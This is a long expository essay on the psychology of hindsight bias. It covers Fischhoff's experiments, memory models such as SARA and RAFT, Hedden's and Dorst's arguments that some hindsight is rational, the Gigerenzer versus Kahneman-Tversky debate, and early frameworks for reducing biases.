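Fischhoff's main proposal was that people immediately and unknowingly assimilate an outcome into everything else they know about the event. On this view, once a student learns that the British defeated the Gurkhas, the British officers' growing caution seems important and the Gurkhas' bravery less so, and the student has no record of how they saw the event before. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, he still traces the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their view of the world.

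Roese and Vohs describe an experiment that fits this idea. The psychologist Linda Carli gave people a story about a romantic encounter, and only some of them read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who knew the ending misremembered details in ways that matched it.

Fischhoff also drew on Tversky and Kahneman's heuristics. People might use the outcome as an anchor. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the Eiffel Tower. Someone guesses that the tower is 100 metres high and then learns that it is 324. When they later try to remember their guess, they start at 324, adjust downwards and stop too early, perhaps at 200.

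Knowing the outcome could also affect judgment through availability, which would make some hindsight bias an availability error about the past. Once people know that the British won, they can easily think of ways it could have happened, and stories that end in a Gurkha victory come to mind less readily. People who judge probability by this ease will conclude that the British were always likely to win. If a vivid story about the future can crowd out others, as Tversky and Kahneman thought, a story known to be true is presumably even harder to set aside.

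### Does the outcome replace the old answer?

In experiments that Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues cite, hindsight bias disappeared when researchers discredited the answer they had given participants. Part of people's earlier state of mind must therefore survive, because if they had assimilated the outcome completely, they could not recover their old view even after learning that the report was false.

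In 1988 a group led by the psychologist Wolfgang Hell proposed that a person's original answer and the correct one both remain in memory, and that the bias depends on which left the stronger trace. People do show more bias after seeing the correct answer three times than after seeing it once. They also show less bias a week after learning it than immediately afterwards, presumably because they have begun to forget it. The longer delays in the Nixon study seemed to increase the bias, but they also gave students more time to forget their own predictions.

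Assimilation may take some effort too. In one experiment, people showed less bias if they had to keep repeating four consonants. In another, the bias appeared in people who were holding a two-digit number in mind but not in those holding an eight-digit number. Participants did these tasks both while learning the correct answer and while trying to remember their own, so the experiments cannot show which step takes the effort.

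### Recalling an answer or rebuilding it

People who try to remember an old answer may retrieve it or may have to work out what they probably said. In *Decomposing the hindsight bias*, Erdfelder and Buchner (1998) built a model to measure these two processes separately. The model is a tree of probabilities in which each branch leads to a different kind of answer.

Suppose someone guesses that a piano has 50 keys, learns that it has 88, and then tries to remember the guess. With probability *r*, they retrieve it and say 50. Otherwise they have to rebuild it. With probability *b*, the rebuilt answer is biased towards 88. With probability 1 − *b*, it is equally likely to be above or below 50. Among the biased answers, a fraction *c* are exactly 88, because the person mistakes the correct answer for their own guess. The rest fall between 50 and 88, at 75 for example.

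In the processing tree model, learning the correct answer can make people less likely to recall their original answer, which is called recollection bias. It can also distort the answer they reconstruct when they can't recall the original, which is called reconstruction bias. To detect recollection bias, researchers compare *r*, the probability of recalling the original answer, for questions with and without revealed answers.

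Nobody can observe which branch a person took. But for any set of branch probabilities, the model implies how often a recalled answer should equal the original, fall between the original and the correct answer, or match the correct answer, among other cases. Researchers count these cases and calculate the branch probabilities that best reproduce the counts.

Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011), in *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, used this method with 194 people, who answered 20 questions whose answers were between 1 and 100. The researchers later revealed half the correct answers and asked people to recall their original answers. Out of 100 questions with revealed answers, people in the oldest group, aged 61 to 95, would retrieve 42 of their own answers (*r* = 0.42) and rebuild 58. About 31 of the rebuilt answers would lean towards the correct one (*b* = 0.53), and about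 4 of those 31 would be the correct answer itself (*c* = 0.12).

The table gives the same calculation for three age groups, per 100 questions.

| Age | Retrieve the old answer | Rebuild it without a lean | Rebuild it with a lean | Give the correct answer as their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 30 | 48 | 10 | 12 |
| 18 to 29 | 64 | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| 61 to 95 | 42 | 27 | 27 | 4 |

The youngest children often replaced their answer with the correct one, while the oldest adults more often remembered an answer close to the correct one. Some of the children had trouble counting past 30, so their results are less reliable. The group aged 18 to 29 had only 16 people, too few to show that their reconstruction bias was greater than zero.

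Learning the correct answer made people only slightly less likely to retrieve their own. The oldest group retrieved 47 percent of their answers when they had not seen the correct one and 42 percent when they had. Without that drop, about 28 answers in 100 would have leaned towards the correct one instead of 31, so nearly all of the bias came from people rebuilding answers they could not retrieve. The drop is probably real. It was not statistically significant in any of the eight age groups, but retrieval fell in all eight, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred.

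Not all studies find that recollection bias stays the same with age. *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2014) cites work using the same tree model in which older adults were more prone to both kinds of bias.

The tree can also reveal differences that the overall size of the bias hides. Gross and Bayen (2017) found hindsight bias in people in a neutral mood, people in a negative mood, and people with symptoms of depression. Recollection bias appeared only in the neutral group, and reconstruction bias was stronger in people with symptoms of depression than in the neutral group. Only 19 people had such symptoms, so this difference needs to be tested in a larger sample.

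Three recent experiments by Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, with 500 people in total, challenge the tree model's assumption that people either retrieve an answer or rebuild it. Judging by the errors people made about their own past decisions, they seemed to combine what they remembered deciding, what they believed they would have decided, and what they would decide now. Within minutes, they were also more likely to forget unsuccessful guesses than successful ones, and they were unaware of this. If this forgetting is common, feedback may harm retrieval most when it shows that a guess was wrong.

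### How a rebuilt answer goes wrong

The tree measures how often rebuilt answers lean towards the outcome, but it does not explain why. In 2003 the psychologists Rüdiger Pohl, Michael Eisenhauer and Oliver Hardt published one explanation, a computer model of numerical estimates called SARA (selective activation and reconstructive anchoring).

Suppose someone's memory contains five heights that seem relevant to the Eiffel Tower: 60, 100, 140, 300 and 380 metres. When first asked how tall it is, they think of 60, 100 and 140, and answer with the average, 100. They then learn that the tower is 324 metres high. In SARA, learning this can strengthen the links between the question and similar numbers, such as 300, and can also act as a reminder that steers the later memory search towards those numbers. When the person tries to reconstruct their guess, they think of 100, 140 and 300, and arrive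 at an average of 180.

This resembles anchoring, but the person need not start at 324 and adjust. Learning the correct answer changes which memories are available, and the person may rebuild the guess in the same way as before. SARA is therefore the closest model to Fischhoff's suggestion about availability, though it deals with numbers rather than stories.

The RAFT model (reconstruction after feedback with Take the Best) applies to choices between options. Take the Best is a rule of thumb in which a person checks cues in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first that favours one option. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *A By-product of Knowledge Updating?*, proposed that people who have forgotten a choice make it again by the same rule, but that learning the outcome has by then filled some gaps in their knowledge.

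Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003), in *How Knowledge and Heuristics Affect Our Reconstruction of the Past*, explain this with the example of Peter, a colleague who bet that Al Gore would beat George W. Bush in the 2000 US presidential election. After Bush won, Peter remembered picking Bush. The table shows what Peter might have known about each candidate, with the most reliable cue at the top.

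| Cue | Gore, before | Bush, before | Gore, after | Bush, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better for economic prosperity | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Charismatic | no | unknown | no | yes |
| President seeking re-election | no | no | no | no |
| Belongs to the party in power | yes | no | yes | no |

Before the election, Peter compares Bush and Gore on a series of cues. The first three do not favour either candidate, but the fourth favours Gore, so Peter bets on him. Once he learns that Bush won, he thinks Bush probably has charisma, since winners often do. He has forgotten his bet, so he goes through the cues again. This time he stops at charisma, one of the first three, and concludes that he must have picked Bush. He misremembers his choice even though he reasoned the same way both times and the outcome changed only one of his beliefs about Bush.

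Two experiments support the main steps. After people learned the correct choice, more of their cue knowledge shifted towards it than away from it, while the knowledge of people who did not learn it shifted equally in both directions. RAFT correctly predicted 83.5 percent of the recalled choices in one experiment and 69.5 percent in the other. Some of these may have been easy to predict, because people often remember a choice correctly. The 1999 working paper by Hoffrage and colleagues reports a stricter test, in which RAFT correctly predicted 75 percent of the cases where recall had shifted in either direction. It also reports that helping people recall what they had known reduced the bias, as expected if altered knowledge causes it.

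Hertwig and colleagues then simulated people who compared the populations of German cities using eight cues, such as whether a city had a team in the top football league. After learning the answer, each simulated person had a 10 percent chance of filling any gap in their knowledge. They measured hindsight bias as the gain in accuracy from the original choice to the reconstructed one, divided by the largest possible gain. The bias was 34 percent for simulated people who knew 30 percent of the facts, and 5 percent for those who knew 90 percent. Even false knowledge could reduce the bias, because it also left fewer gaps to fill.

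They thought this explained why Christensen-Szalanski and Willham had found less hindsight bias in people who were familiar with a task. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that outcomes only fill gaps. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's finding is also uncertain. Roese and Vohs report that Guilbault and colleagues, who used more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation between expertise and the bias.

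RAFT also cannot predict which gaps a person will fill, and as it stands it does not cover numerical estimates. But Kreis (2021) pointed out that its central idea, that the bias comes from improved knowledge, can be tested with such estimates. Anchoring on the correct answer requires learning that answer, but if the bias comes from improved knowledge, other relevant facts should cause it too. For example, people who learn the heights of several other towers should misremember their guess about the Eiffel Tower.

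In a later replication, Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) found that people's memories of their estimates shifted after they learned the values of other objects of the same kind, and that their estimates improved, according to the abstract of *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*. Kreis argues in a dissertation that this makes hindsight bias more than a superficial distortion of memory. The result is hard to explain by anchoring on the correct answer, because these people never saw it. It does not decide between RAFT and SARA, because the newly learned values could also join the numbers that come to mind when someone rebuilds a guess.

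### Looking for a story

Unlike almanac facts, wars and company collapses unfold through a series of events, and people who learn how they ended usually want to know why. Blank and Nestler (2007), in *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, combined several earlier proposals into causal model theory. In this theory, people who learn of an unexpected outcome search for its causes, give more weight to facts that could have led to it, and neglect facts that point elsewhere. Once they have connected these causes to the outcome, it seems inevitable.

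Roese and Vohs link hindsight bias to the psychologist Robyn Dawes's argument that people oversimplify causes when they look back. Before an election, most people accept that many influences could combine to produce many results. Afterwards they have only one result to explain, and they look for the few causes that led to it, easily overlooking that the same causes might have produced a different result.

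An outcome should therefore seem more inevitable when people can explain it. Yopchick and Kim tested this in 2012 with a fictional battle. Some people learned who had won and read one further fact. If the fact was relevant, such as that the winners had better discipline, people overestimated how likely that victory would have seemed to a reader who didn't know the result. If it was irrelevant, such as that the winners began by marching west, they showed no bias. If the more disciplined side lost, the bias reversed, and people thought such a reader would have expected that side to win.

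SARA and causal model theory can both explain these results, but a simpler possibility is that the further fact alone changed the estimates in all three cases. Good discipline is a reason to expect victory whether or not one knows who won, and as Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues describe the experiment, the control group did not read that fact. A better test would give everyone the same facts and tell only some people the outcome.

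Surprise can either increase or reduce hindsight bias. Being surprised by an outcome is good evidence that you did not expect it, so surprise should reduce the bias. But surprise also makes people look for an explanation, and if they find one, the outcome may come to seem obvious. In 2003, the psychologist Mark Pezzo separated these effects by distinguishing initial surprise, which people feel when an outcome contradicts their expectations, from resultant surprise, which remains after they have tried to explain it.

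According to Pezzo, people who are not initially surprised by an outcome show no hindsight bias, because they expected something close to it. People who are surprised and find an explanation show the most bias. People who are surprised and cannot explain the outcome show little, or even underestimate what they could have predicted ("I never would have known that").

In 2011, Calvillo and Gomes found a matching pattern with animated traffic scenes, some of which ended in a crash. People who had already seen a scene judged when a naive viewer would realise a crash was coming. Their estimates were unbiased for unsurprising crashes, too early for moderately surprising ones and too late for very surprising ones.

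A separate group of people had rated how surprising the crashes were, so the researchers did not have to infer surprise from the size of the bias. But a single rating cannot distinguish initial surprise from resultant surprise. Unless researchers measure the two separately, a theorist can explain any result by claiming afterwards that people's search for an explanation succeeded or failed.

### Ease and blame

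People may also mistake how easily they understand an outcome for how easily they could have predicted it. This applies the idea of ease of retrieval to explanations. Roese and Vohs cite studies in which people who gave two reasons for an outcome showed more hindsight bias than people who gave ten, presumably because two reasons are easier to find. The difference disappeared when people could attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. In another experiment, people showed hindsight bias more often when the questions appeared in easy-to-read colours.

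These studies should be interpreted cautiously because ease-of-retrieval effects have held up poorly in large replications. The colour experiment is useful because it changes how easy a question feels without changing how many reasons people consider.

Hindsight bias also seems to depend on what people wanted to happen. Orit Tykocinski found that after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his supporters overestimated how likely his defeat had been by more than the winner's supporters did. Tykocinski called this retroactive pessimism. People soften a disappointment by deciding that it was bound to happen, which gives them less reason to dwell on what might have been.

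Other studies have found that people hurt by an outcome considered it less foreseeable than others did. Mark and Mellor (1991) asked people about layoffs that had happened, on average, more than two years earlier. Workers who had lost their jobs thought the layoffs had been less foreseeable than workers who had kept theirs or other members of the community did. The laid-off workers may have wanted to avoid thinking that they should have prepared. Or workers who saw the layoffs coming may have already left for other jobs, so that those who were laid off really were more surprised. That second explanation cannot account for what happened in a later stock market game, where players who lost a lot rated the result as less foreseeable than players who gained a lot or were unaffected.

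The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked different questions. Tykocinski asked how likely an outcome had been (inevitability), while Mark and Mellor asked whether people could have seen it coming (foreseeability). A disappointed person can believe both that nothing could have stopped the outcome and that they could not have known about it in advance.

Roese and Vohs add that hindsight bias depends on whether people had control over the outcome. Someone who made a bad investment has a reason to call the loss unforeseeable. A football fan who watched a defeat isn't responsible for it and can enjoy feeling that they knew it would happen.

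Mark and Stephanie Pezzo tried to bring these cases into one model in 2007. If people can easily blame a bad outcome on something outside themselves, they think it was predictable. If they cannot explain it, they call it bad luck and show little bias. If it was so clearly their own fault that they cannot deny it, they accept that they should have known, though they may not admit this to others. The model covers the evidence, but it has the same weakness as the theory of surprise. To make a prediction, a researcher must know beforehand which causes people will find easy to accept.

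Motives can change the bias, but they are probably not its main cause. Almanac questions, such as how many keys a piano has, produce unusually large effects even though few people care about the answers. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found an asymmetry in the bias. Knowing that something happened appears to influence people more than knowing that it did not, as in the Nixon study. They took this as a sign that the main cause is the way people process information. It is not clear why a wish to look clever would produce that difference.

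### Separating the causes

Roese and Vohs assign these causes to the three components of hindsight bias. In their model, failing to recall a judgment and updating one's knowledge mainly distort people's memory of their judgments. Searching for an explanation mainly makes outcomes seem inevitable. The feeling of ease and the motives for control and self-esteem mainly affect how foreseeable people think the outcome was. SARA, RAFT and the tree therefore best explain "I said it would happen", and causal model theory explains "it had to happen".

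Some evidence supports the division. In 2010 Nestler, Blank and Egloff found experimentally that the three components can vary separately. In an earlier study, Blank and Nestler reported that people looking back on Leipzig's failed bid for the 2012 Olympics saw the result as both inevitable and unforeseeable. This would be hard to explain if one process produced both beliefs, but people could hold both if they find a convincing explanation only after the event and remember that they did not have it before.

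But the match between causes and components may partly reflect how researchers have worked. They developed SARA, RAFT and the tree using factual questions and remembered answers, but developed causal theories using stories and judged probabilities. In *On Being Wise After the Event*, Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007) concluded that no single theory explained every form of the bias, and suggested that different studies may have investigated different things. To separate the causes, researchers would need to change one at a time and measure all three components in the same people.

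## When are these judgments mistakes?

People are sometimes right to change their minds after learning an outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth made this point in 1974 with an urn that holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets two red and two blue. The fifth ball is blue. Before that draw, the right estimate of the chance of drawing blue was 50 percent. Afterwards it is higher, because the fifth ball is further evidence about what the urn contains.

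How much higher depends on what the person believed at the start. Suppose they thought every proportion of blue balls was equally likely. By Bayes's rule, the chance of drawing blue is the number of blue balls drawn so far plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two. That chance is 1/2 after four draws with two blue, or (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), and 4/7 after five draws with three blue, or (3 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2). A person who now thinks the fifth ball had about a 57 percent chance of being blue has reasoned correctly.

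They would be wrong, though, to say they had thought so before the draw. They would also be wrong to criticise a friend who bet on red, because the first four balls gave no reason to prefer either colour.

Both mistakes can do harm. Fischhoff and Beyth imagined a forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance, sees it happen, and remembers having said 50 percent. The forecaster may then decide to prepare better for 50 percent events and be unprepared for the next event that looks 30 percent likely. An accurate memory would have shown that the information was poor and that more surprises were likely.

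*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* gives the usual standard for blame, which is that an evaluator should consider only the information that the decision maker had or failed to obtain. A manager who left a warning unread can be at fault for not knowing its contents, but nobody is at fault for not knowing the future. Bernstein and colleagues think an Italian court probably overlooked this difference when it held that a group of scientists and a former government official should have known more about the risk of an earthquake.

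Fischhoff and Beyth believed that, outside urn problems, most increases in the probability people assign to an event after it happens just make the past seem less surprising. They could not prove this, because nobody can calculate the right probabilities for an event like a presidential visit.

### Hedden's defence of hindsight

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden defines hindsight bias as any increase in a person's confidence that some evidence supported a hypothesis, once the person knows that the hypothesis is true. The usual definition requires an overestimate, but Hedden's leaves open whether the increase is a mistake, and he thinks that many such increases are justified.

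Hedden's main example is a juror who has to decide how likely a train derailment was, given what the railway company knew at the time. She will probably give a higher estimate if she knows that a train did derail. Hedden points out that the juror has not seen all of the company's evidence. In the study behind the example, people read expert testimony, a safety board's declaration that the track was hazardous, and the company's appeal against it, but a long-serving employee would know things that no briefing contains. Evidence points towards truths more often than towards falsehoods, or nobody could learn from it. The derailment is therefore a sign that the evidence the juror has not seen pointed towards a derailment.

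Suppose she thinks the company's private inspection records were equally likely to show a risk of 10 percent or 30 percent, so her estimate is 20 percent. A derailment is three times as likely if the risk was 30 percent. After learning of one, she should think there is a 75 percent chance that the records showed 30 percent, and her estimate should rise to 25 percent (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 10). If she raises it to 40 percent, she has gone too far, because neither possible figure was that high.

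In general, the estimate should rise by the variance of the possible figures divided by their average, which here is 100 ÷ 20, or 5 points. This assumes that each figure would have been reliable, meaning that events rated at 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time. The same rule applies to the urn. A juror who was already certain how strongly the company's evidence supported a derailment should not change her estimate.

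Hedden also defends people who have all the evidence but are unsure how strongly it supports the hypothesis. For example, a researcher with raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer might forget how to write one step of a formula. One version of the step puts an exposed person's chance of cancer at 99.9 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, so the researcher settles on 50 percent. If the person then gets the cancer, the first version was almost certainly right, so the data had almost certainly pointed to cancer all along.

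To generalise this, Hedden starts from a widely accepted view about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what your evidence supports. If an expert tells you that your data support a hypothesis more strongly than you thought, you should become more confident in the hypothesis. In probability theory, if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. Learning that the hypothesis is true should therefore make you more confident that the data strongly supported it. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, later argued that nearly all evidence is partly higher-order.

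One objection is that a perfectly rational person would never be unsure what the evidence supports, because anyone can in principle work that out by reasoning alone. Hedden replies that logic may be unable to answer some of these questions, such as how to trade off a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Hedden also argues that even a flawless reasoner could have grounds for doubt, using a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone proves a theorem and then hears that her coffee contained a drug that makes 99 percent of people reason badly without noticing. She should not be certain of her proof, even if she is in the 1 percent the drug doesn't affect. Hedden adds that if the objection succeeds, hindsight bias shows only that people are not logically perfect, which was already known.

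In a published reply, *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, Gerken (2024) accepts Hedden's core insights but argues that psychologists have often recognised them and designed their studies accordingly. The urn example supports this reply, since Fischhoff and Beyth used it to explain why they studied remembered predictions instead. Whether the defence works therefore depends on the task participants were given in each experiment.

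### Do the experiments survive the defence?

The students in Fischhoff's Experiment 2 rated an outcome about 9 percentage points too likely when they tried to ignore having been told it. They had the whole passage in front of them, so they weren't missing any evidence, but they may have been unsure how they would have judged it without knowing the ending. With four possible outcomes, the average probability is 25 percent. A student who thought that a reader without the ending might reasonably say either 10 or 40 percent should, by the rule above, move from 25 to 34 percent, a rise of 9 points.

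So a sensible student could have produced the average result. The calculation is generous to the students, since it assumes that either reading of a short passage about an obscure war would have been perfectly reliable, and nobody measured how unsure they were. But the design also misled them, because Fischhoff assigned the outcomes to groups without regard to which one the passage supported, and most of the reports were false. The students had no way of knowing that the outcome they read carried no information about the passage. Their answers were biased, since they differed systematically from those of people who had read no outcome, but that alone doesn't make the answers unreasonable.

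Some people who seem unable to ignore an outcome may also be answering a different question from the one researchers intended. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people under hindsight instructions put the probability of the actual outcome at 59 percent on average. When the researchers then asked the same people for a foresight judgment, the average fell to 49 percent, about the same as for people who made the foresight judgment first. These people could set the outcome aside when the instructions made clear that they should, which is hard to reconcile with Fischhoff's finding that students could not.

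The memory design is a harder test for the defence, because the earlier answer is on record. In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, Dorst (2024) extends Hedden's argument to this design. The paper's example is a guess about how confident Dorst's brother is that Dorst likes broccoli. A reader who learns that Dorst does like it should raise the guess, because the brother probably had some idea. Dorst argues that people should treat their own past opinions the same way if they are unsure exactly what those opinions were and think their opinions tend to track the truth.

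If you no longer know exactly what probability P you gave an event, learning that the event happened should raise your estimate of P by the covariance between P and the event (how strongly the two go together), divided by the probability of the event. The rise is positive whenever you trust your earlier judgment at all. Dorst adds that the argument does not justify a rise of any particular size, and that people who know exactly what they thought should not change their estimate.

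Readers who commented on Dorst's post objected that participants in these experiments are asked what number they gave, which is a plain fact. One compared hindsight to seeing the answers after an exam, which doesn't entitle you to claim that you really knew them. Dorst replied that a stated number is only an estimate of what a person really thinks, so the later estimate may be more accurate. Even if so, this doesn't justify the errors in the Nixon study, because Fischhoff and Beyth told participants to give the same probabilities they had given before.

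Dorst's argument still applies to students who had forgotten their numbers, because the outcome is also a clue to the number. But guesses that use this clue properly should be right on average. The students' original predictions were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 100 percent and were mostly well calibrated, so the events that happened must have had an average rating of about 70 percent. A student who remembered only that an event had happened should guess 70. That would be too high for events originally rated at 50 and too low for those rated at 90, and the errors would cancel out.

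On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted, a student who had given 70 percent to an event that happened recalled giving about 80, and recalled answers were too high for every original answer below about 86. This suggests that the students relied on the outcome more than they should have, though the check is rough because the line describes typical answers and the average of 70 is a reconstruction.

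The defence also fits awkwardly with *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*. Hedden's argument best supports higher ratings of how foreseeable an event was, but in this study those ratings fell by an average of 12.6 points after people learned the outcome. People did show the bias when they recalled their earlier expectations, which had been recorded. Their recollections shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome.

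Blaming someone more after a bad outcome can be partly justified. Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that courts have worried so much about hindsight bias that they neglect the legitimate uses of outcomes as evidence, since a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision. Suppose that 1 surgeon in 10 is careless, and that careless surgeons lose 5 percent of their patients while careful ones lose 1 percent. After a death, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 10 percent to 36 percent. Suspicion is reasonable, but the surgeon was still probably careful. The death is also weaker evidence once an investigator has seen a full record of the operation.

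### Gigerenzer against Kahneman and Tversky

Hedden disagrees with the psychologists about one bias, but Gigerenzer had been challenging the standards behind the whole research programme since the 1980s. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Kahneman and Tversky answered in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), and Gigerenzer replied in the same journal with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996).

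Much of the argument was about a fictional woman called Linda. People read a description that makes her sound like a feminist, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer cannot be more probable than the first. This principle is called the conjunction rule.

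Gigerenzer objects that some statisticians think probability applies only to repeated events, so a researcher cannot fault people for breaking its laws when they judge whether one woman is a bank teller. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in ordinary English. Between 20 and 50 percent of people also seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, a reading that makes their answer sensible.

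Kahneman and Tversky replied that most people follow the conjunction rule when asked whether someone is more likely to die within a week or within a year. They added that the public does not share those statisticians' reluctance to assign probabilities to single events. Gigerenzer found it odd to defend a standard by appealing to ordinary people's intuitions when the standard is used to show that those intuitions are wrong.

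They also disagreed about frequencies. When researchers ask how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description, the share of people who break the conjunction rule falls from about 85 percent to 20 percent or less. Problems that require Bayes's rule also become easier when they use counts instead of percentages, and half to three quarters of people answer correctly. Kahneman and Tversky objected that frequency judgments can be badly biased too. In one of their examples, which involves availability, people estimate that a stretch of prose contains more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with N in sixth place, though every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has N in sixth place.

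Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed frequencies remove every error, and had proposed models of when they do. He added that the "-ing" result may depend on people answering the two questions separately, in which case nobody contradicts themselves. That is a fair point about consistency, but the estimates still cannot both be right, because there is a true number of such words, whatever one thinks about the probability of single events.

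Most of the classic work on availability also tests for errors that don't depend on a philosophy of probability. For example, the two patterns of X's each have 512 paths. The same is true of work on recalled predictions. A statistician who thinks it meaningless to give Nixon's meeting with Mao a probability can still agree that a student who wrote 40 and remembers 60 has made an error. Gigerenzer's objection to single-event standards does apply to Fischhoff's Experiment 1, where there was no correct probability of a British victory, but Fischhoff had conceded that himself.

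Gigerenzer's complaint that the heuristics are vague is more damaging. When people ignore how common something is, Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to representativeness. When people rely on it too much, they can attribute this to anchoring, so their theory can accommodate either result. Availability has a similar problem, since explaining the answers to two wordings of the path problem took two different heuristics. But the complaint applies less to availability than to representativeness, because Tversky and Kahneman often measured what people could recall instead of inferring it from their mistakes.

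Gigerenzer argues that a heuristic can only be judged in the environment where people use it. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy* concludes that researchers should study judgment under conditions representative of those in which people normally make it. Availability looks better when studied this way. People who judged a wider range of letters ranked them quite well, and Pachur found that people's rankings of causes of death are far more accurate than a ranking based on news coverage. But a heuristic that usually works will still fail in unusual conditions, and some of those, such as the decades between floods, matter a great deal. Representative studies measure how often people make mistakes, and experiments like Tversky and Kahneman's show how those mistakes happen.

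### Good processes that give wrong answers

Hedden thinks that people can be correct to raise their estimate of how likely an event was after learning that it happened. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer accept that the higher estimate is often wrong, but regard hindsight bias as a by-product of keeping knowledge up to date, which is useful. In an example of their RAFT model, a man named Peter misremembers picking Bush to win because the election result filled a gap in what he knew.

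People who learned new facts in the later replication also made better estimates, which is some evidence for the benefit. But people can learn without losing the old answer. Peter could have written his bet down and still updated his view of Bush. Losing the old answer can also cancel some of the benefit, because people need to know what they decided if they are to learn from delayed results. Sawa and colleagues found that people forget unsuccessful guesses, from which they have most to learn, more readily than successful ones. The updating of general knowledge does not obviously explain this difference.

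Availability has a similar defence. Lieder (2020) defines rationality as using the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing power, an idea known as resource rationality. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) applies this idea to the way people overestimate rare disasters. In principle, choosing well means weighing every possible result of an action by its probability. People don't have time for that, so they imagine a few results and decide based on those.

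Suppose a mountain shortcut saves ten minutes but carries a 1 in 100 chance of a crash as bad as losing 5,000 minutes. The average loss from crashes is 50 minutes a trip, so the driver should not take the shortcut. A driver who imagines five trips, with crashes at their true rate, has a 95 percent chance of imagining no crash and judging the shortcut good. Suppose instead that each imagined trip has a 50 percent chance of ending in a crash, and that the driver corrects for this by counting each crash at a fiftieth of its loss and each safe trip's saving at about double. The driver will then imagine at least one crash 97 percent of the time, and will make the right decision whenever that happens.

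The drawback is that a driver who goes by what comes to mind will greatly overestimate how common crashes are. Lieder and colleagues argue that people's minds work roughly like this, imagining outcomes more often the more extreme they are. They report that their model also explains biases in memory and in choices between gambles.

The account explains why a bias might be worth having, but it covers only part of what psychologists attribute to availability. It does not explain misjudgments about words that start with K or about small committees, because neither is extreme. It also does not explain why people let flood insurance lapse, since a flood is just as terrible nine years later and nothing in the model implies that people would stop imagining it. The bias itself may be smaller than assumed, given how weakly drama affected people's rankings of causes of death. Arguments of this kind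 also need independent evidence for their assumptions about how much time and effort thinking takes, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some such assumption.

### What should be corrected?

These views differ on which judgments need fixing. If Hedden is right, a juror who thinks a derailment was more foreseeable after learning that it happened may have a better opinion than before, and hiding the outcome from her withholds evidence. Hedden also doubts the value of asking people to think of reasons for the opposite result. On this view, people's judgments need correcting only when they shift further than the outcome warrants or shift to protect their self-esteem. Correcting the excess is difficult because measuring it requires knowing how unsure people were.

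The by-product account implies a more convenient target for remedies. They need not interfere with what people learn from an outcome, but they should preserve a record of what people thought before it. A remedy should count as successful if people report their earlier judgments accurately, even if their present opinion of the event has changed completely. Similarly, the aim with blame is to judge what someone should have known separately from what turned out to be true.

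Gigerenzer would mainly change how problems are presented, since the same person may fail with percentages and succeed with counts. Kahneman and Tversky's reply implies that some errors will persist in any format. Resource-rational theorists care more about the decision than the estimate. Teaching drivers how rare crashes are could make their estimates more accurate but their choices worse, if they then stopped thinking about crashes. Correcting the estimate is worthwhile when someone needs the number itself, as a health ministry does when it divides a budget between diseases.

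## Is there a theory of how to reduce biases?

Possible remedies for a bias include warning people about it, paying them for accuracy, teaching them a better method and rewriting the question. A theory of bias mitigation would predict which of these should work on a given bias, and roughly how well, before anyone had tested them all. Psychologists have proposed several frameworks since the early 1980s, and most sort errors or remedies into types.

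### The task, the judge or the match

In his 1982 chapter *Debiasing*, Fischhoff sorted remedies by the assumed source of the bias. The task may be at fault because the experimenter asked a confusing question or gave people no reason to try. Clearer instructions or a prize should then remove the bias. The people making the judgments may be at fault and need training. Or the people and the task may both be reasonable but badly matched, so the experimenter should put the problem in a form that suits the way people think.

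The scheme offers three explanations for why people thought that K is more common at the start of words than in third place. The task may have been at fault, because they misread the question or did not care about the answer. The people may have been at fault, because they had never learned that ease of recall can mislead. Or the match between people and task may have been at fault, because the question required them to search for words by their third letter, which people do badly, and they would have done better with a page of text to count. Payment made no difference in that study, so indifference is an unlikely cause, but the scheme gives no reason to prefer either of the other explanations.

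The same problem arises with hindsight bias. People may misunderstand an instruction to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they may not know about the bias, or they may be trying to recall an earlier opinion they no longer remember.

Fischhoff thought of debiasing partly as a research tool. He compared it to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn when they can trust it and why it works. If a remedy makes a bias disappear, people's judgment improves and researchers learn something about the cause of the bias.

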